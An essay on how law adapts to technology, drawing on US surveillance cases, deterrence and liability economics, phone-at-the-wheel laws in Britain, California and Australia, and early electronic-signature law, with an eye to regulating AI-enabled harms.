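The Supreme Court has had to decide what happens to a constitutional right when an unstated practical limit on police surveillance disappears. In *United States v. Jones*, police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment but disagreed about why. The majority relied on the fact that police had attached the device to the car to gather information. Justice Alito relied on the four weeks of monitoring, and Justice Sotomayor accepted both reasons.

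Alito had made Surden's point during the oral argument, when he said that before computers most privacy came simply from "the difficulty of traveling around and gathering up information" (quoted in Blackman, 2011, *From United States v. Jones*).

Justice Scalia, who wrote for the majority, replied that the Court's earlier cases suggest police may lawfully watch a suspect by eye, even if that takes a large team and help from the air (quoted in Blackman 2012, *Instant Analysis*). If police may spend a lot to learn something, it seems odd to stop them from learning it for less, since the suspect loses the same privacy either way.

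More of an old harm may call for a different kind of rule because it can reach people whom the cost of inflicting it used to protect. A police force that can afford to follow only ten people will probably choose ten it has reason to suspect. If following someone costs almost nothing, the force no longer has to choose, and everyone else loses that protection even though the law on following suspects is unchanged. Examining one suspect's case won't reveal this reason for a new rule, because it depends on the total amount of surveillance.

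Six years later, the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to phone records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone, covering 127 days. It had court orders, but these required less evidence than a warrant does. Because Carpenter's phone companies already held the data, the government relied on the third-party doctrine, which Kerr had defended for its neutrality. By five votes to four, the Court refused to extend the doctrine to records that were "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled", and held that police generally need a warrant for them. The majority also stressed that the records let police reconstruct the past movements of someone they had not suspected at the time. No surveillance team could have done that, whatever its budget, so the records gave police a new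 power as well as making an old one cheaper to use.

The Court described its decision as narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. That left lower courts to decide how to treat other kinds of location data. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's records. Police in Virginia used it to find out which phones had been near a robbed credit union, and the federal appeals court split seven to seven on whether this was a search. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that it was. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) reports the vote as six to three. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was good enough.

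So it took eight years for the Court to extend a ruling about one kind of record to a closely related kind. Such delays are a drawback of technology-specific law, even when judges make it. But the Court could extend the protection without waiting for Congress, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't mention any particular technology.

### Keeping the balance

Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that courts have for generations adjusted the rules on searches and arrests when new tools changed the balance of power between police and criminals. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither side has any tools and the rules give the police a certain amount of power. New tools can then increase or reduce that power. A flashlight lets an officer see into dark places, while a telephone lets conspirators plan a crime without meeting where an officer might see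 them. When a tool makes evidence much easier for the government to get, judges tend to tighten the rules, and when it makes evidence much harder to get, they tend to loosen them, so as to keep police power steady.

Kerr's theory also covers tools that help criminals, which makes it useful for AI. Police normally need a warrant to search a house, but they can search a car for the same evidence without one. Kerr explains the difference as a response to the advantage that cars gave criminals. The courts changed the rules for collecting evidence without having to redefine smuggling or robbery for people who drove. A legislature worried about AI-made fakes could similarly keep the offence technology-neutral and make it easier for investigators to identify anonymous uploaders, though that would also reduce the privacy of innocent uploaders.

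Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory is a form of originalism, the view that the constitution's original meaning should govern, and shares all of that view's problems. He also thinks most of Kerr's examples fail to show that courts behave as the theory predicts. Kerr concedes that the balance in Year Zero might have given the police too much power or too little. He claims only that judges try to restore that balance, not that they succeed.

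This objection matters outside constitutional law. Before AI, the number of frauds and fake nudes depended on what the available tools happened to allow, and no legislature ever chose that number as acceptable. Returning to it is a natural first target, but lawmakers have to justify that target by the harm itself. This matters little for fraud, because almost everyone would like less of it than there was before AI, but it matters a great deal for copying, because cheap copying also brought benefits that few people would give up.

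Kerr and Surden might seem to disagree about timing. Surden wants policymakers to identify threatened interests before a technology spreads. Kerr wants the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early mistakes last. In 1928 the Court held that wiretapping was not a search, and it took 39 years to reverse itself. In 2001 it restricted police use of thermal imagers partly because the public did not generally use them. About a decade later, simple infrared thermometers cost around $50, and Kerr was no longer sure that the restriction applied.

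But Kerr's advice is for judges. He wants courts to wait partly because delay encourages legislatures to act, and he thinks legislatures can adapt more easily than courts while a technology is changing. Both arguments therefore allow an early statute, provided the legislature is willing to revise it.

### When a precise rule pays for itself

Kaplow's 1992 analysis gives a different reason why the number of incidents matters. A precise rule takes the legislature extra work to make, but only once, and it saves work every time it is applied. Kaplow concluded that rules become more attractive as the conduct becomes more frequent.

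Some illustrative figures show how strong the effect is. Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million more to make than a standard and saves $500 each time someone applies it. It breaks even after

$2,000,000 ÷ $500 = 4,000 cases.

With 500 cases a year, the rule saves $250,000 a year and repays its cost in eight years. With 50,000 cases, it saves $25 million a year and repays its cost in about a month.

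This also weakens one of the main arguments for general wording, which is that detailed rules go out of date. If a harm is common enough, a detailed rule can be worth writing even if nobody expects it to last. Suppose the technology changes so quickly that the legislature has to replace the rule after three years. At 500 cases a year, the rule would have saved $750,000 by then, and the public would have lost $1.25 million on it. At 50,000 cases a year, it would have saved $75 million, leaving the public $73 million better off.

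More cases also mean more mistakes. A precise rule will sometimes get a case wrong that a judge applying a standard would have got right. If those errors cost $600 per case, averaged over all cases, the $500 saving becomes a net loss of $100 per case, or $5 million a year at 50,000 cases. A large number of cases therefore favours a precise rule only if the legislature knows enough to be precise about the right thing.

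None of this means a legislature has to name AI, since a neutral statute can be just as precise about, say, what counts as consent. Naming a technology can make proof easier, as with laws against holding a phone at the wheel, because an officer can see the phone. But a fake picture usually doesn't show which program made it, so a prosecutor under an AI-specific offence would have to prove an extra fact, which would raise the cost of each case and reduce the saving.

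### The same fine deters less

The older economic theory of deterrence helps to explain why a good law can stop working. Surden summarises it from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. A person breaks the law if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost, and the expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = probability of punishment × penalty.

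The probability combines the chance that someone detects the offence with the chance that a court then convicts the offender.

Suppose that people commit 1,000 offences a year and prosecutors have the staff to bring 100 successful cases. Each offence has a 10% chance of leading to punishment, so a $10,000 fine has an expected cost of $1,000. Then suppose that AI multiplies the number of offences by ten while the number of prosecutions stays fixed. The chance of punishment falls to 1% and the expected cost of the fine falls to $100, so the same law loses nine-tenths of its deterrent effect. The table compares some ways of restoring that effect, again with invented figures.

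| | Offences | Successful prosecutions | Chance of punishment | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| After AI, nothing else changed | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |
| More prosecutions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| A higher fine | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Some of each | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | $25,000 | $1,000 |

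Even these responses would not fully restore the old position, because the expected penalty was only part of what held people back. A fraud that would gain someone $1,200 isn't worth committing if it takes $500 worth of effort and carries an expected penalty of $1,000, for a total cost of $1,500. If AI reduces the effort to $5, the total falls to $1,005 and the fraud becomes profitable even before the chance of punishment changes. As other people make the same calculation, the number of offences grows and the chance of punishment falls for all of them, which tempts more people. To restore the original total of $1,500, the expected penalty would have to rise from $1,000 to $1,495. Surden's hidden restraint in this example is the $500 of effort, which the old penalty relied on although the statute didn't mention it.

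The model is crude, since a fifteen-year-old who makes a fake nude for a group chat is unlikely to be calculating the expected penalty. But it does show what has gone wrong, and the remedies that follow from it are more enforcement or higher penalties, neither of which requires a new definition of the offence.

A legislature might want a higher penalty for people who use AI, on the ground that their offences are cheaper to commit and harder to trace. A heavier sentence for offences with many victims, or for hiding one's identity, would fit that reason better, because AI use is a poor proxy for both features. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in one fraudulent letter gains very little from it, while someone who runs an old-fashioned call centre may defraud thousands. The heavier sentence would also apply whether or not the offender used AI.

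### Detection can get cheaper too

The calculation assumed a fixed number of successful prosecutions, but AI may increase that number. Software can compare thousands of scam messages and identify those that probably came from the same sender. If AI let the same prosecutors bring ten times as many cases, the chance of punishment would return to 10%. Defences can also improve. A filter that stops nine out of ten scam messages would cancel out a tenfold increase in the number sent.

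*Chatrie* shows how much a new source of data can help police, although the data was location data, not AI. Police had witnesses and camera footage of a credit union robbery but could not identify the robber. They obtained anonymous records of 19 phone users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list to nine and then to three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The Supreme Court reported that Google received 982 such requests from American investigators in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but added that nobody is sure how often the technique works.

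AI also helps to detect offences, which is a good reason not to forecast its harm only from what it does for offenders. A legislature that assumes a tenfold rise in fraud and ignores better filters could be solving a problem that banks have already dealt with. But tools that restore the chance of catching offenders can also make it easier to watch everyone else, which removes an old restraint on surveillance. That was the difficulty in the location cases. Detection is also of limited use when the fraudster lives in a country that won't extradite him.

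### Preventing harm or paying for it afterwards

More prosecutions and higher fines both come after the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when it is better to regulate people's behaviour in advance and when it is enough to let victims sue. Regulation might require a factory to fit a safety device, while liability makes the factory pay if someone gets hurt.

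The people who carry on an activity tend to know more than a regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Liability encourages them to use that knowledge because they may have to pay for harm, whereas a regulator with poor information may demand the wrong precautions.

Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts have to act only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone, including those who are careful.

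Regulation can be preferable to lawsuits when offenders have little money. Someone with $5,000 has no more to fear from a judgment of $1 million than from one of $5,000. This also limits the usefulness of the $100,000 fine in the table, since many offenders could never pay it.

Finally, regulation looks better when the people who cause harm are unlikely to be sued. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

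The last two considerations, limited assets and a low chance of being sued successfully, are serious for many people who misuse AI. If someone who owns $5,000 makes a fake that does $50,000 of damage, and has a 5% chance of being sued successfully, their expected payment is 5% of $5,000, or $250. That is 0.5% of the damage, so liability gives them almost no reason to stop.

Shavell's analysis is therefore a fairly strong argument for acting before the harm occurs. But it concerns when to act, and his considerations apply equally to factories, drivers and fireworks. A regulator also cannot inspect millions of people before they type a request into an app, so advance regulation is realistic only if there is somebody else to regulate.

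### Going upstream

The law might place a duty on the company that makes or runs the tool. There are far fewer toolmakers than users. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers receives each request before it produces the picture, and it can refuse. The police see the picture only after somebody complains, if at all. Lawyers and economists often say that the law should place a duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, an idea they associate with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the toolmaker can prevent a thousand fakes for less than the police would spend finding one user, putting the duty on the toolmaker looks sensible.

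A duty to build limits into a product can replace the restraint that cheap technology removed. Surden contrasts a speed limit, which drivers can break if they accept the risk of a fine, with a computer that prevents the car from going faster than 100 miles an hour. The computer acts in advance, so nobody has to catch the driver. He similarly describes digital locks on music and films as an attempt to restore the obstacle to copying that computers had removed.

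Digital locks also show the risk of blocking legitimate uses. A lock that stops a pirate can also stop a teacher from copying a short clip for a class, which the law may allow. Safeguards in an AI tool carry the same risk, since a request for an urgent message in a manager's voice may come from someone training staff to recognise fraud.

How much this matters depends on the actual numbers, and it's easy to invent some that strongly favor upstream duties. Suppose users make 10,000 harmful fakes a year, and finding and prosecuting the maker of one fake costs $5,000. Suppose also that a safeguard costs three toolmakers $1 million a year each and prevents 7,000 of the fakes. The safeguard then costs about $429 per fake prevented, which seems far cheaper than prosecution.

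The safeguard also imposes costs on lawful users. If it refuses 100,000 harmless requests a year, and each refusal costs the user $20 in wasted time, the total rises from $3 million to $5 million, or about $714 per fake prevented. Some offenders will also switch to a tool without the safeguard, perhaps a model they can download and run on their own computer. If half of the 7,000 fakes reappear this way, the cost doubles to about $1,429 per fake prevented. The duty is still cheaper than prosecution. But if a wrongful refusal costs the user $200 instead of $20, the total becomes $23 million, or about $6,571 per fake prevented, which is more than the police would have spent.

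The comparison is rough, since prosecuting one offender may deter others, and preventing a fake spares the victim, which a later conviction cannot do. Even so, it shows that the cost of a safeguard matters less to a legislature's decision than how often it blocks innocent people, what they lose when it does, and how easily offenders can go elsewhere. Advocates of upstream duties tend to talk about the safeguard's cost, perhaps because toolmakers can estimate it.

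This is also where naming AI makes the most sense. The operator of an image generator can refuse certain requests or mark pictures as artificial, but a pencil manufacturer can't, so a law that imposed these duties on everyone who supplies a tool for making pictures would be far too broad. Naming AI, or describing what the relevant systems do, limits the duties to suppliers who can comply.

The argument does not cover every upstream duty, though. A legislature can ban "nudifying" tools without mentioning AI by forbidding anyone to supply a product designed mainly for making sexual images of people without their consent. The toolmaker is also not always the one who can prevent the harm most easily. With voice-clone fraud, it may be the victim's bank, which can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the voice on the phone came from a computer or a human mimic.

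## What did laws on phones at the wheel add to careless-driving law?

Drivers could break the law by letting a phone distract them long before any statute mentioned phones. In Britain, careless driving means driving worse than a competent and careful driver would, whatever the reason. Australia's model road rules require drivers to have proper control of their vehicles. California's nearest equivalent is reckless driving, which requires wilful or wanton disregard for safety. Legislatures still added phone rules, mainly because police can prove phone use much more easily than bad driving.

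### What police have to prove

Suppose a driver texts for a mile on a quiet road but stays in lane. To convict the driver of careless driving, a court must find that the driving fell below the required standard. It can take the texting into account, but the driver can argue that nothing went wrong. A ban on using handheld phones makes the texting itself an offence, so an officer who sees it doesn't also need evidence that the person drove badly.

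The National Transport Commission, which develops model road rules for Australia's states and territories, compared the rule on "proper control" with the rule on phones in *Developing technology-neutral road rules for driver distraction* (2020). The model rules do not define "proper control", so new officers sometimes found it hard to decide whether a driver had lost it, which made their decisions harder to defend in court. Under a precise phone rule, an officer only has to decide whether the driver did what the rule bans. Preliminary figures showed that police issued far fewer penalties under the proper-control rule than under the phone rule, even though drivers spend more time on ordinary distractions, such as eating, than on devices.

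A yes-or-no offence is also easier to enforce with cameras, because a photograph can show a phone in someone's hand but can hardly show whether that person has proper control of the car. During a six-month pilot in New South Wales, roadside cameras checked 8.5 million vehicles and caught more than 100,000 drivers using phones illegally, or more than one in 85. The state planned to make 135 million checks a year by 2023. At that volume, Kaplow's argument that frequent conduct justifies a precise rule applies easily.

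Another argument for phone laws is that they take the decision away from drivers. A general duty to drive carefully relies on each driver's own view of what is careful, and that view is unreliable when it comes to phones. The commission cites research in which 97.5% of drivers drove significantly worse while doing a second task, although many people believe they are an exception. In an Australian government survey, 79% of drivers agreed that talking on a phone raises the risk of a crash, but 21% admitted that they sometimes used a phone at the wheel for things like texting or browsing.

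However, a device rule also covers people who are driving safely. Under the Australian rules of 1999, a rideshare driver could not tap a phone in a dashboard mount to accept a job, even while waiting at a red light. The app gave drivers about 15 seconds to respond, so they had to pull over quickly, lose the fare or break the law. Legislatures accept that the rule will cover some safe drivers because it makes the offence easier to prove.

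### A British rule from before the camera phone

How easily an offence can be proved depends on how the law is worded, and Britain's wording lasted less than two decades. A regulation in force from December 2003 prohibited driving while using a handheld mobile phone, or a similar device that "performs an interactive communication function". The examples it gave were sending or receiving messages and images, and providing internet access.

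In August 2017 Ramsey Barreto drove slowly past a serious accident in Ruislip, west London, and held his phone up to the window to film it for 10 to 15 seconds. Magistrates convicted him, but the Crown Court quashed the conviction. In *DPP v Barreto* (2019), the High Court agreed with the Crown Court.

The judges relied on the statute behind the regulation, which referred to a "mobile telephone or other hand-held interactive communication device". They thought the word "other" put phones in the same category as the other devices, which the regulation covered only when someone was using them to communicate. Filming is not communication, so Barreto had not committed the offence. The prosecution objected that on this reading a driver could legally write emails with the phone in flight mode. The court did not need to decide that point, but it suggested that writing a message might count as part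 of sending it.

Oddly, the distinction meant that the same thumb movement could be legal or illegal depending on which speaker played the song. Another driver had already won an appeal after using his thumb to change the music stored on a phone in his hand, but the High Court later held that changing a track playing through a car's Bluetooth stereo was interactive communication.

The rule went out of date because of the activity it named, "interactive communication". In June 2003 the transport department had explained that it wanted to prohibit a type of activity because this seemed more practical than trying to define devices. When the regulation took effect, people mostly used phones to call and text, and very few phones had cameras. "Interactive communication" described those uses fairly well, but it did not describe the danger, which was that drivers looked away from the road and took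 a hand off the wheel. Snow (2019), in *'Interactive Communication' and Driving*, asks whether it should matter if the driver is holding a phone or a camera, and it is hard to see why it should matter for road safety.

The High Court said that filming at the wheel, as Barreto did, could be strong evidence of careless or even dangerous driving. Prosecutors could still have charged him with the general offence of careless driving, but they would have had to prove that he drove badly while passing slowly in a line of other cars.

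The government consulted on a broader rule in 2020, and an amendment took effect in March 2022. The amended rule prohibits almost any use of a handheld device that can send and receive data, whether or not the device is online. This includes taking a photograph or checking the time. Drivers may still pay by phone in a stationary car, for example at a drive-through. The rule does not cover a driver who films with a digital camera that cannot connect wirelessly, so a prosecutor would have to use the general offences.

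### One map, two Californian appeals

The effect of the wording is easier to see in California, where courts considered almost identical conduct under two versions of the law. A 2006 statute banned "using" a phone while driving unless the phone allowed "hands-free listening and talking" and the driver used it that way. In 2008 the legislature separately banned reading and writing text messages.

Steven Spriggs was stuck in heavy traffic when he picked up his phone to look for another route on a map. A highway patrol officer cited him, and a traffic court ordered him to pay $165. In *People v. Spriggs* (2014), the California Court of Appeal reversed the conviction, ruling that the 2006 statute only prohibited holding a phone while talking on it. The court reasoned that legislators would have written "hands-free operation" or "hands-free use" if they had meant to ban every handheld use. The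 judges found the narrow wording unsurprising because most mobile phones in 2006 were just telephones.

After *Spriggs*, an officer who saw a phone in a driver's hand had not necessarily seen an offence, because the driver might have been reading a map. The law firm BBK told police in a bulletin that they would need to describe what the driver did while using the phone, such as looking away from the road for a long time or crossing abruptly into another lane. That is close to the evidence a general driving offence requires, so the phone rule had lost much of its advantage.

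The legislature rewrote the law in 2016. An early draft again prohibited "using" a phone, but a committee warned that courts would give the word the narrow meaning it had in *Spriggs*. The final text, in force from January 2017, prohibits "holding and operating" a phone. Drivers may touch a phone fixed to the windscreen or dashboard, but only with a single swipe or tap.

Nathaniel Porter later received a citation for looking at a map on a phone in his left hand. He argued that he was only looking at the phone, not operating it, and the first appeal court agreed. In *People v. Porter* (2025), the California Court of Appeal reinstated the conviction and his $158 fine. The court found that "operating" had no plain meaning in the statute, so it turned to the legislative history. Committee reports described a ban on handheld use for any purpose and listed maps, video and photography as new dangers.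 Under Porter's reading, a driver could legally watch a film on a handheld phone if he started it before setting off.

Under the court's ruling, a driver may still hold a phone that is switched off or locked, because holding it is then no different from holding a cup of coffee. This fits the wording of the statute, but it means an officer has to notice whether the phone is locked.

It took eleven years, two appeals and a new statute to settle whether Californians may read a map on a hand-held phone while driving. The general word "operating" helped in the end because legislators did not have to list every app, but it did not make the case easy, and Porter could reasonably have read the statute in his own favour.

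### Australia's search for a neutral replacement

In May 2018, Australia's transport ministers asked the National Transport Commission to review rules that dated from 1999. One covered mobile phones and another covered television receivers and "visual display units". States had to decide for themselves how far either applied to newer devices such as smartwatches. The commission published an issues paper in December 2018, consulted on draft options in 2019 and made its final recommendation in November 2020. It compared four options:

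- Keep the existing rules.
- Write a fully prescriptive set of rules, listing what drivers may and may not do with each broad class of device. These would also prohibit looking away from the road for more than two seconds.
- Drop the device rules and rely on performance-based ones, chiefly the duties to have proper control and a clear view of the road.
- Adopt a hybrid, with a list of permitted and prohibited interactions alongside the general duties.

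The commission estimated the effects in Australian dollars. It assumed that technology distracts drivers in 2.34% of fatal crashes and 4.16% of others, which together cost about $578 million a year. It then assumed that there would be 25% more of these crashes without the existing device rules, so the rules were worth about $144 million a year. It also assumed that clearer rules would add between a tenth and a half of that benefit, and that abolishing the device rules would lose the same amount. The table shows the gains and losses compared with keeping the old rules. The last column is the sum of the others.

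| Option | Crashes involving devices | Crashes from other distractions | Cost of complying | Total, A$ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | +14.4 to +72.2 | −16.4 to 0 | +1.05 | about −1 to +73 |
| Performance-based | −72.2 to −14.4 | 0 | +15 | about −57 to +1 |
| Hybrid | +14.4 to +72.2 | 0 | +1.05 | about +15 to +73 |

The $15 million saving under the performance-based option comes from drivers no longer having to buy phone mounts. Under the other two options, rideshare drivers would save $1.2 million because they could accept jobs without pulling over, while couriers would spend $150,000 on voice-controlled navigation.

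These figures are weaker evidence than the table may suggest. The commission acknowledged that it had very little evidence for some of them. The performance-based option comes last because the commission assumed that drivers would use their phones more if nothing explicitly prohibited it. That assumption is reasonable, given how poorly drivers judge themselves and how rarely police penalised a lack of proper control, but it is also the one that most needed testing. Even on the commission's figures, the performance-based option roughly breaks even in the best case.

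The hybrid is easier to defend over the fully prescriptive option. Police agencies said they would struggle to tell how long a driver had looked away, so a two-second limit, though precise, would have been unworkable. It could also have penalised drivers for things the rules meant to allow. The hybrid left out the limit and kept the proper-control rule for everything not on the list. Almost 90% of those who responded to the consultation on the question supported the hybrid.

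The commission calls the hybrid technology-neutral because it applies to interactions, such as entering text, and not to one product. This is true in a limited sense, since the rules treat a phone and a tablet alike but still sort devices into groups. Drivers may tap a built-in or mounted screen for permitted functions, but may not type or scroll on it. They may not touch a smartwatch at all, and must keep a loose phone out of sight while its display is on. None of these device rules covers reading a paperback at the wheel, so only the requirement to keep proper control applies.

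The National Transport Commission says that in November 2020 ministers agreed to work towards amending the road rules as it had recommended. The new device rules were in the model law by 2023, but model rules are not binding until a state or territory adopts them. Transport Australia's *New driver distraction rules in Victoria* (2023) reported that Victoria's rules took effect on 31 March 2023. In *New road rules for portable devices come into effect today*, the motoring club RACV conceded that the rules were complex, which it attributed to the range of devices that can distract a driver.

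Other governments kept their own versions. South Australia still had a rule headed "Use of mobile phones" in 2023, when its government amended it in the *Australian Road Rules (Miscellaneous) Amendment Rules 2023* (2023). The Australian Capital Territory revised its own rule on "mobile devices" that December in the *Road Transport (Road Rules) Amendment Regulation 2023 (No 1)* (2023).

The model law's rule was built around types of behaviour, but within three years of the ministers' decision it needed an amendment to add a new type of device. The Parliamentary Counsel Committee's *Australian Road Rules Amendments 2023* (May 2023) added a category for devices attached to bicycle helmets and inserted it into several existing definitions.

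### Did the bans prevent crashes?

*More sweeping cellphone laws reduce crash rates* (2022) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The study compared monthly crash rates from 2015 to 2019 in California, Oregon and Washington, which broadened their phone laws in 2017, with those in Colorado and Idaho, which already banned texting and did not extend their bans. The researchers adjusted for unemployment, miles driven and the legalisation of recreational marijuana.

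The researchers counted rear-end crashes because police records often miss distraction, and because earlier research had linked phone use more strongly to rear-end crashes than to any other type. The table compares the three laws and shows how the rate of rear-end crashes with injuries changed relative to the two control states.

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader law took effect | January 2017 | October 2017 | July 2017 |
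| Prohibited act | Holding and operating | Holding | Holding |
| Expressly covers brief stops in traffic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base fine, first and second offence | $20 and $50 | $265 and $440 | $136 and $234 |
| Change in rear-end injury crashes | +2% (not statistically significant) | −9% | −11% |

When the researchers included crashes without injuries, the rate fell by 8% in Washington and did not change in California. They left Oregon out of that comparison because the state had changed which minor crashes people had to report.

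The pattern suggests that simple wording helps. If the law prohibits holding a phone, an officer doesn't need to know what is on the screen. The IIHS pointed out in 2022 that a Californian could, at least in theory, admit holding a phone but deny using it. Porter later made much the same argument and won his first appeal with it.

But the three laws differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the fines. The gap between the fines may also be smaller than it looks, since Porter had to pay $158 in a state with a base fine of $20. Enforcement also differed. Convictions in Oregon rose by 50% in 2018 and another 27% in 2019, while citations in Washington rose by 74% and then 11%. California's convictions rose by 19% in 2017 and 20% in 2018, then fell slightly. Clear wording may have encouraged police to write more tickets, or police may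 have made phones a higher priority. The study also measured the effect of broadening existing rules, which may not match the effect of a first ban.

Earlier American research was even less consistent. The National Transport Commission lists studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute in 2010, Ehsani and colleagues in 2014 and Roper in 2017 that found slightly worse crash outcomes after phone or texting bans. Other studies found fewer deaths or hospital admissions. Rudisill and colleagues reported the most favourable result the Commission discusses in 2018, with about 10% fewer deaths in crashes not involving alcohol while a general ban on handheld calls was in force.

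That result is surprisingly large. In American records for 2017, 9% of fatal crashes were classed as affected by distraction and 14% of those as involving a phone, so phones were recorded in about 1.3% of all fatal crashes. Police certainly miss some phone use, because drivers rarely admit it. Still, a ban could hardly prevent 10% of deaths unless the records miss most crashes involving phones. It seems more likely that the estimate also includes the effects of other differences, such as safety campaigns that states ran at the same time.

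Drivers' reactions could explain some of the disappointing results. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggested that people who kept texting after a ban held their phones lower to hide them, and so looked further from the road. Others may have moved their calls to a headset, which is legal but does not necessarily make them attentive. A ban that police rarely enforce may also change behaviour for only a few months. Phone laws therefore seem able to reduce crashes, but passing one does not guarantee that it will.

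### The hands-free objection

A ban on handheld phones addresses only part of the distraction that phones cause. California's legislators knew this when they considered such a ban in 2006. According to the analyses they received, a phone conversation can make drivers much less aware of the road whether or not they are holding the phone. The bill's author called it a minimal restriction that would let drivers keep both hands on the wheel, although it didn't require them to. Governor Schwarzenegger acknowledged when he signed it that hands-free calls distract people too.

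The evidence on how much hands-free calls distract drivers is mixed. A 2018 review by Caird and colleagues, cited by the National Transport Commission, found that hands-free conversations impair driving about as much as handheld ones. In a 2009 study of commercial drivers, Olson and colleagues linked hands-free calls to a lower risk of crashes and near-crashes. Calls may keep tired lorry drivers alert, or drivers may save their calls for easy stretches of road, so the result need not mean that talking makes driving safer in general.

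The ban also leaves out many other distractions. A 2016 study of 3,500 drivers by Dingus and colleagues compared the odds of a crash during various activities with the odds during undistracted driving. Dialling a handheld phone multiplied the odds by about 12 and texting by about 6. Reading, on paper or on an e-reader, multiplied them by almost 10, and reaching for a stationary object by about 9. Talking on a handheld phone, the target of many early laws, multiplied them by only 2.2. If lawmakers had ranked activities only by the risk in each moment, they would have dealt with reading and reaching for objects before handheld calls.

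One decent reply is that people text far more often than they read novels at the wheel, so texting can cause more crashes in total even if each minute of it is less dangerous. Another is that a legislature can cover other distractions with a general rule. Washington's 2017 act pairs its ban on handheld devices with a separate offence for eating, grooming or any other activity that distracts a driver. Police can enforce that offence only after stopping the driver for something else.

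A ban on hands-free calls would also lose the main advantage of a device rule, because an officer cannot easily tell a driver on the phone from one who is singing. The commission considered restrictions on voice controls impossible to enforce, and a survey found that 57% of Australian drivers would probably oppose a complete ban. The law therefore treats handheld and hands-free calls differently largely because of what police can see and what the public will accept. Those are reasonable grounds for the distinction, as long as nobody takes the lack of a ban on hands-free calls as evidence that they are safe.

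### What carries over to AI

Texting at the wheel is dangerous even on the many journeys that end safely, so police need a way to act before anyone gets hurt. The phone rule lets them act on phone use alone, without separate evidence of danger. Many harms that AI amplifies do not require such a substitute for evidence. If a student circulates a fake nude of a classmate, the harm has already happened and the picture is evidence of it. Investigators are more likely to lack the name of the person who made it, and an AI-specific rule will not provide it.

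Drivers are also unusually easy to identify, because they are sitting in a car with a number plate. When the registered owner is a company, the state can press it to name the driver, which was one purpose of the Queensland Government's *Transport Legislation (Distracted Driver and Other Matters) Amendment Regulation 2021* (2021). A scam email has no identifier as reliable as a number plate, and its wording seldom reveals whether a language model wrote it, so an offence that named AI would be harder to prove than the phone offence.

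The comparison with phone bans works better where an organisation uses AI openly. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants will usually have a contract and records, so a regulator can prove the employer uses it without first proving that anyone suffered discrimination. A duty that applies to every employer using such software, such as a duty to test it, could be as simple to enforce as a phone ban. It would also share the phone ban's weakness, because it would apply even to employers whose software is fair.

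The drafting problems apply more directly to AI rules. "Listening and talking" and "interactive communication" described how most people used phones when the rules were written, but both were out of date within about a decade. A law that defined fake images by how today's generators make them would probably become outdated in the same way.

*Barreto* also supports Ohm's point about background rules, because prosecutors could still use the careless-driving offence when the special wording failed.

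## What did electronic-signature laws show about writing a technology into a statute?

Phone laws restrict something dangerous, whereas legislatures in the 1990s wrote electronic-signature laws to encourage more people to do business by computer. They still had to decide how much to say about the technology. Utah wrote one method of signing into its statute, while most countries that legislated later named no method. The European Union accepted every method but gave one class of signature a stronger legal effect.

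### Laws that assumed paper

Many laws required people to put something "in writing", sign it or keep the original, and their drafters had paper in mind. By the 1990s it was unclear whether an email was a writing, or whether a name typed at the bottom was a signature. The introduction to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques. These laws made it hard for banks to process cheques electronically, because customers needed the paper back.

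The rules on what counted as a signature on paper had never been very strict. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can adopt. In the guide to one of them, UNCITRAL (1999) notes that some countries accepted a stamp, a perforation or a printed letterhead as a signature. Courts might well have accepted a typed name too, but a company needs to know whether a contract is valid before relying on it. Regular trading partners could agree to accept electronic messages, but a private agreement can't override a mandatory legal requirement.

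### How a digital signature works

An electronic signature can be anything from a typed name to a fingerprint scan. A digital signature is a particular kind that uses public-key cryptography. The signer has two mathematically related keys, which are just large numbers. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who needs to check the signature. The United Nations' *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* describes the process, which software carries out in three steps:

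1. The signer's software runs the document through a hash function, which turns it into a short number that works as a fingerprint. Any change to the document produces a different fingerprint.
2. The software transforms the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature, which usually travels with the document.
3. The recipient's software calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it.

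A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the document's fingerprint is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4^7 = 16,384 = (496 × 33) + 16, so the signature is 16.

The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

16^3 = 4,096 = (124 × 33) + 4, which gives back the fingerprint, 4.

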